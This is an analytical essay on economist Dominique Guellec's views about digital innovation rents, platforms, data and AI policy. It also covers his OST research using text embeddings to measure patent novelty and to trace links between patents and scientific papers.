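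His own figures do not rule out the alternative explanations. In the manufacturing study, labour's share of income was higher in low-skilled industries where unions were stronger. Between 2000 and 2014, finance and insurance employed 24.9% of the best-paid 1% of American executives, and IT-related services employed 24.1%. IT-related services had a much smaller share of total sales, though, so their executives were more over-represented.

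A purely digital explanation also fits the timing poorly. Saez and Zucman (2020), in *The Rise of Income and Wealth Inequality in America*, estimated that the top 1% received 10% of American pre-tax income in 1978 and about 19% in 2018. According to Piketty and colleagues, the increase came first from labour income and, since 2000, mostly from capital. Rents from software fit the later period better than the earlier one, when few people had internet access.

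Weak competition policy could explain much of the same evidence. In *The Great Reversal* (2019), the economist Thomas Philippon argued that American markets became concentrated because regulators had grown lax and companies lobbied for protection, while European markets, with access to the same technology, became more competitive. Philippon's argument helps explain the differences between countries in Guellec's data. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Guellec also thought antitrust policy helped determine whether newcomers or incumbents won.

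Paunov and Guellec objected that taxes would fall on rents that reward innovation as well as those that come from blocking competitors. They preferred to use competition policy, patent rules, access to data and support for small new companies to prevent the second kind from arising. This is sensible in principle, but a company such as Google profits from both.

Guellec observed in the chapter that the main companies in AI were the same as in the internet business, partly because both fields depend on large amounts of data. By 2026, two of the three companies with the strongest public models, OpenAI and Anthropic, were newcomers. This partly supports his view that digital markets stay open to challengers, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested billions in these newcomers, so the incumbents also shared in their success.

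### Platforms and data

When he spoke to policymakers and managers, Guellec was less certain that concentration would outweigh new entry. In *Science and Innovation in the EU*, a presentation in Paris in September 2017, Guellec (2017) described digital markets as polarised between global superstar companies, mostly American and Chinese, and lively start-ups. He wanted Europe to have more superstars, helped by a more complete single market and more venture capital. By his own theory, having more superstars would also tend to raise top incomes in Europe. In *Politiques d'innovation*, a presentation of February 2018, Guellec (2018) listed the forces for concentration and for new entry but left their net effect an open question.

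He returned to the question in the April talk, which Élisabeth Bourguinat wrote up. Online platforms tend to become monopolies because users want to be where other users are. Yet they also open markets to others. For example, a potter near Limoges who once depended on passing tourists can now sell to customers in Hong Kong through Amazon. Guellec thought competition authorities faced a dilemma. Perhaps they should leave the market alone, since Microsoft had displaced IBM and Google had displaced Microsoft, or perhaps the new leaders had become too entrenched to be displaced.

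He had no solution for Google. He asked which state would nationalise it or break it up, and pointed out that a break-up would destroy useful links between its services. He also thought it was probably too late to build a European rival.

Guellec said in the talk that digital innovation reduced creative destruction, which seems to contradict the paper. His reason was that companies could update a product without replacing it, so they worried less about hurting their own sales. Both statements can be true if updates protect a company's existing products while making it easier for other companies to compete with them. He added that frequent updates had not raised productivity much. Productivity growth had been slowing for at least ten years, and a daily software update brings a smaller gain than a big step in traditional innovation.

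Much of the talk was about data, which he regarded as the main source of innovation. He said it would be naive for an economist to recommend that everyone share their data because sharing costs almost nothing. A company that has to give its data to competitors has less reason to collect them, and some data are too personal to publish. Michelin's president had worried that giving Amazon access to Michelin's data would eventually turn the tyre maker into an Amazon subcontractor. Guellec doubted that Walmart or Carrefour could exploit Amazon's data as well as Amazon does, even if Amazon opened all of them.

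This resembles the trade-off in his work on patents, except that a patent reveals the invention and eventually expires, while a company can keep its data secret indefinitely. Economists would usually suggest a market for data, but Guellec admitted that one was barely developing, partly because much data has little value outside its original context and buyers may not know what data exists.

He also described a source of inequality that does not depend on rents. Data can move anywhere, but skills mostly stay where they are, so data go to the people, companies and cities that can use them best. Guellec said that the fifth arrondissement of Paris had gained far more from digital technology than the Larzac, a rural plateau in southern France. He was replying to the writer Frances Cairncross, who predicted in 1997 that better communications would make distance matter less. Policies that reward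 only the best laboratories can widen such gaps, and he called for other measures to balance those policies.

Support for business R&D can miss new services, because they often need little R&D. OECD's *An introduction to the STI Outlook 2018* (2018) put the share of American business R&D that government funded directly at 14.1% in 2009 and 6.8% in 2016. More generous tax incentives across the OECD had more than made up for the decline in direct funding, but a company with no R&D to deduct gains nothing from them. Guellec suggested widening the French research tax credit to cover activities such as training and the spread of technology.

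### Artificial intelligence

Guellec ended the April talk by discussing AI. He said that gene editing was transforming genetics, but AI was transforming everything, including genetics. He expected AI to change the distribution of income and the balance of power between states, and mentioned the race between China and the United States.

Guellec was particularly worried about machines' ability to persuade people. He had met an Amazon manager whose team analysed customers' words, voices and even eye movements to work out their emotional state. He thought machines would one day be far more persuasive than car salesmen or politicians, and said this would make the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, look like child's play.

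He was more cautious about what AI could do at the time. In 2018 it could recognise speech and images, predict consumer behaviour and optimise industrial production, but it could not yet produce concepts. He recalled that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove a major new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

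Guellec drew a lesson about research funding from the failed forecast. For about sixty years, AI researchers had won public money with promises they could not keep, and governments had periodically cut them off. Yet this money, which seemed wasted, kept the field going until private investors took over. He wanted governments to remember this when they tried to fund only research with "real" prospects. One success can't show that such patience usually works, though, because people tend to forget the fields that never produced results.

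By 2018 companies were deciding how AI developed. Governments could not match the salaries that Google paid, and the few specialists left in public research also had ties to the private sector. Guellec compared this situation with the growth of financial derivatives around 2000, when governments were worried but could not afford the experts who might have helped regulate them.

He suggested several things governments could still do. They could run research programmes with companies, which need universities to train future experts, and make better use of public data on weather, tax and health. They could also influence what companies developed by buying AI for public services. He called for standards on safety, discrimination, manipulation and the explanation of algorithmic decisions, but the write-up gives no detail on who would enforce them. Finally, he proposed international coordination,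 noting that when Europe adopted strict rules on personal data, Facebook immediately announced that it would not apply them to the rest of the world.

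## What has he worked on since leaving the OECD?

Guellec left the OECD in August 2019 and joined the OST a month later, returning from policy to measurement. He explained the project he had come to lead in *Measuring technological innovation* (2019), an interview with Hcéres, the OST's parent body. Patent counts and citations partly reflect applicants' legal habits and strategies, as his own studies of overlong applications had shown. Guellec wanted to use the text of patents, which describes the inventions themselves, to estimate how new each invention was and how much it influenced later ones, and then add up the results for companies, research bodies and countries. He expected the work to take two years.

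The OST dates from 1990 and in 2015 became a department of Hcéres, the independent public authority that evaluates French universities, laboratories and degree courses. Hcéres was under threat of abolition for almost a year, according to SNCS-FSU's *Pour l’évaluation régulière des laboratoires, pas des projets* (2026), a statement by a researchers' union. A joint committee of parliament dropped the plan in January 2026 and both houses confirmed this in April, according to Le Snesup (2026). The OST therefore remains part of Hcéres. In July 2026 it released a study of France's scientific standing, announced in LaLIST's *Rapport OST-Hcéres No 2026-1 : La France dans la compétition scientifique mondiale* (2026).

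Recent figures from Hcéres support the doubts about French science that Guellec expressed in 2013. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* reports that France's share of articles in the most prestigious journals has fallen by 51% since 2005. China's rise explains part of the fall, because its growing share reduces those of other countries, but Italy, Spain and South Korea have also overtaken France.

It is less clear whether Guellec is still at the OST in late 2026. The most recent dated work with this affiliation is a September 2024 report. Under the general rules of Hcéres (2026), scientific advisers work one to three days a week on renewable terms of up to four years, so he could have stayed on or left without much notice.

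### How text becomes an indicator

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. A language model calculates it after learning from many documents which words tend to appear in similar company. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and texts about similar things point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows line up:

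cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

Here |x| is the length of the arrow, the square root of x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ². The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a patent from 2000 has the embedding (3, 0, 4), one from 2005 has (0, 3, 4) and one from 2010 has (0, 4, 3). All three vectors have length 5.

- 2005 and 2000: (0×3 + 3×0 + 4×4) / (5×5) = 16/25 = 0.64
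- 2005 and 2010: (0×0 + 3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96

The 2005 patent is fairly unlike the one before it, which suggests novelty, and very like the one after it, which suggests impact.

With millions of patents, someone has to choose which earlier ones to compare a new patent with. A near-copy of one old patent can still differ greatly from the average old patent, so comparing it with the average would make it look new. Similarity to later patents is also weak evidence of influence, because several companies may have been developing similar technology independently.

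In 2019 Guellec defined novelty as the distance in meaning between a patent and earlier patents, and based impact on the distance to later ones. His team then wrote programs to compare each year's patents with those of earlier or later years and sort them by similarity. But a 2021 presentation of the work by Kachouh, Bousquet-Melou and colleagues, *Plongements de textes de brevets et optimisation du calcul d’indicateurs*, contains no formula for turning the sorted list into a score and no results for novelty or impact.

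### The 2020–21 project

The project ran from October 2020 to June 2021. Guellec worked with Ziad Kachouh, Aymeric de Carfort and Hermann Woehrel at the OST, Jean-Marc Deltorn at the University of Strasbourg, and Patrick Bousquet-Melou at CRIANN, a computing centre in Normandy. They took English titles and abstracts from PATSTAT, a patent database that Hcéres credits Guellec with setting up when he was at the EPO. One collection held 3.3 million European patents, and a larger one, which also included American patents, held 8.5 million.

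The team removed punctuation and common words and reduced the remaining words to their basic forms, so that "having improved stability" became "improve stability". They then tried several models. Doc2vec is a small neural network that learns to predict a word from its neighbours and gives each document a vector. FastText works in a related way. TF-IDF is much older and only counts words, giving more weight to rare ones.

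They tested the models on pairs of European patents, some with a citation between them and some without. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random pair with a citation as more similar than a random pair without one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best version of doc2vec scored 0.974, TF-IDF 0.972 and fastText 0.970.

The neural networks had almost no advantage over counting words, probably because the test was too easy to reveal a difference between the methods. Patents that cite each other usually belong to the same field, while two random patents rarely do, so a model can score well just by telling fields apart. Novelty depends on much smaller differences within a field, and good scores on this test don't show that a model can detect them.

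Much of the work went into computing. Comparing 300,000 patents with a million others means calculating 300 billion similarities. The team spread the task over several graphics processors, which let it process the patents of 2007 in under four minutes with 12 numbers per embedding and in 31 minutes with 48.

### Which science does a patent draw on?

The next large study applied embeddings to a different problem, tracing inventions back to scientific research. The EPO funded it through a grant programme. *Mapping the Links Between Science and Technology With Citations and Semantics* (Liu, Amdaoud and colleagues, 2024) compared the papers that patents cite with the papers that most resemble the patents. The team was Jianying Liu, Mounir Amdaoud, Wilfriedo Mescheba, Justin Quemener, David Sapinho and Guellec at the OST, with Deltorn in Strasbourg.

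They had good reason to look beyond citations. In 33 interviews that they quote, 30% of the patents inspired by science cited no scientific work, and inventors considered half of the scientific citations unimportant.

The team chose quantum cryptography, which uses quantum physics to protect messages; CRISPR, a tool for editing genes; and CAR-T cells, immune cells that doctors modify to attack cancer. They used American patents because the US office has five to ten times as many in these fields as the EPO. They computed the embeddings from titles and abstracts with SPECTER2, a neural network that other researchers had trained to place scientific articles near the articles they cite. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each patent and every earlier paper in the same collection, and listed the 100 closest papers for each patent.

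The results of the two methods matched only weakly. Patents that cited more papers also tended to be closer to the scientific literature, but most of the correlations were around 0.2. On average, only 12% of the papers cited by a CRISPR patent were among the 100 papers closest to it, and for CAR-T patents the share was 10%. (The study's text gives these figures for patents with at least 50 citations, but its tables give 7% and 6% for the most heavily citing group.) These shares are far higher than chance would produce, since each collection contained tens of thousands of papers, but they are low for a model trained on citations.

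Liu and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that a citation often concerns a single idea, while an abstract describes a whole topic. To check this, they compared every claim in a patent with every paragraph of a paper and kept the closest match. They then paired each cited paper with an uncited one whose abstract was equally similar to the patent. If single ideas matter, the cited paper should usually contain the closer passage. It did in 64% of the pairs for quantum cryptography, but only in about 55% for CRISPR and 54% for CAR-T, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With thousands of pairs, the effect is statistically solid, but it is small in the two biological fields.

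The other explanation is that many citations have little to do with the invention. US applicants may cite too much because they fear the penalties for leaving something out, or they may bury the important sources under irrelevant ones. One CRISPR patent cited 1,126 papers. In both biological fields, the more papers a patent cited, the less they resembled it on average. The team found no such decline in quantum cryptography, where patents cite far fewer papers. This fits with padding, although a broad patent would also have honest reasons to cite many distant papers.

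They therefore proposed combining the methods by taking the papers a patent cites and keeping those whose full text is most similar to the patent's. They checked this on discoveries that the same people had both patented and published, where the paper on the discovery should rank first among the patent's citations. They also looked at papers cited in both the American patent and its European equivalent, because the European Patent Office asks for fewer and more relevant references.

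| | Quantum cryptography | CRISPR | CAR-T cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted patents in the core sample | 872 | 931 | 561 |
| Median number of papers cited, where any | 5 | 32 | 27 |
| Cited paper has the closer passage | 64% | 55% | 54% |
| Paper on the same discovery comes first | 60% | 15% | 70% |
| Paper also cited at the EPO comes first | 52% | 26% | 47% |

Across 8,199 American patents from all fields, with about ten citations each, the paper on the same discovery ranked first in 60% of cases, which is a good result. For CRISPR patents, however, its average position was 26.5 out of about 48, roughly what a random order would give. Liu and colleagues point out that many CRISPR patents have several matching papers and only one can rank first. That would explain some second and third places, but hardly an average in the middle of the list.

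The study also covers which papers are likely to be cited in a patent. Among CRISPR papers published up to 2019, 13% were cited by a patent in the field. Open access papers had 1.9 times the odds of being cited, which would raise a 13% chance to about 22%. Papers with funding or an author from industry also tended to have more citations. International teams did slightly worse in CRISPR, perhaps because applied research is less international than basic research. These results don't prove that open access makes inventors use a paper, since researchers may be more willing to pay for open access when their paper is promising.

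The model was weak at forecasting. The team fitted it on papers up to 2015, then used it to predict whether patents would cite papers from 2016 within two years. For CRISPR, 88% of its predictions were correct, but it found only 2 to 7% of the papers that patents later cited. Predicting that patents would cite none of the papers would have been about as accurate. For CAR-T, it found 45 to 60% of the cited papers, and about half of its positive predictions were correct.

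### Does the choice of model decide the result?

The main objection to all this work is that the results can depend on which language model is used. In *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024), Ganguli, Lin and colleagues measured how similar American patents of the same year were to each other from 1836 to 2023. With TF-IDF, similarity rose between 1850 and 1950 and then levelled off. With GTE, a modern embedding model, it fell throughout the period. An economist using TF-IDF would conclude that inventors were crowding together, while one using GTE would conclude that they were spreading out.

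Ganguli and colleagues trust GTE more, for good reasons. They tested seven models on interference cases, where the US patent office had found independent inventors claiming the same thing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GTE scored 0.64 and PaECTER, a patent model, scored 0.65, against 0.44 for TF-IDF. GTE also best matched people's judgments of similarity. Interference cases became rarer over almost 150 years, as one would expect if inventors were spreading out. TF-IDF may have gone wrong because it responds to shared wording, and patent lawyers can use the same phrases for very different inventions.

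This is a serious problem for the 2021 project. TF-IDF and doc2vec scored nearly the same on its only reported test, which could not have shown whether two models produced different trends. The indicators Guellec had in mind, novelty and impact, compare patents from different years, so they differ somewhat from what Ganguli and colleagues measured. Ganguli and colleagues also used GTE to repeat an earlier study of "breakthrough" patents, which are unlike their predecessors and much like their successors. Some of the study's broad patterns held up, which is mildly encouraging for Guellec's approach.

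This is less of a risk for the 2024 study, because it covers a few recent fields and makes no claim about long-run trends. Liu and colleagues also compared three models on 8,317 patents. SPECTER2 ranked the paper on the same discovery first in 6,454 cases, a related model trained on patents did so in 6,185, and PaECTER in 6,029. They concluded that the choice of model did not affect their analysis. This is too confident, because all three models were trained on citations in much the same way and could share the same faults. The comparison also used titles and abstracts, which had helped to identify the matching papers. The team rules out that kind of test elsewhere in the study for this reason.

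A group at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich built Pat-SPECTER to match patents to papers. In *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) created it by training SPECTER2 further on 300,000 European patents. They gave each model they tested a patent and 30 papers, five of which the patent cited, and had it rank the papers. Pat-SPECTER did best on two of three measures and trailed slightly on the third, within the margin of error.

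The 2024 comparison, in which plain SPECTER2 beat Pat-SPECTER, used a different task, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Rose and colleagues mixed cited papers with randomly chosen ones, which are fairly easy to tell apart, while Liu and colleagues looked for one paper among others that the same patent cited. The best model may depend on the task, as Ganguli and colleagues advise economists to assume.

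The Munich group's findings support Guellec's team on citation padding. The group found that the papers cited in a patent resemble it less in countries where applicants must disclose everything relevant, such as the United States and Israel. This comparison between legal systems is better evidence of padding than a decline in similarity within American patents alone.

### A book review and OECD events

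Guellec has also kept up his interest in Schumpeter. He reviewed *The Power of Creative Destruction* (2021), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel, under the title "Will Capitalism Save the World?". Cairn, a platform for French journals, lists the review in a 2023 issue of *Books & Ideas*. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel argue that innovators need the prospect of market rents, but that successful firms then use them to keep newcomers out, so governments and civil society have to restrain these firms. Guellec had discussed the same conflict in his chapter on digital innovation.

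He has returned to the OECD as a guest. An OECD speaker profile describes him as an OST adviser who uses AI to map how new ideas emerge and spread, but it gives no date or talk title. According to another OECD profile, this research can also help assess how disruptive an invention is.
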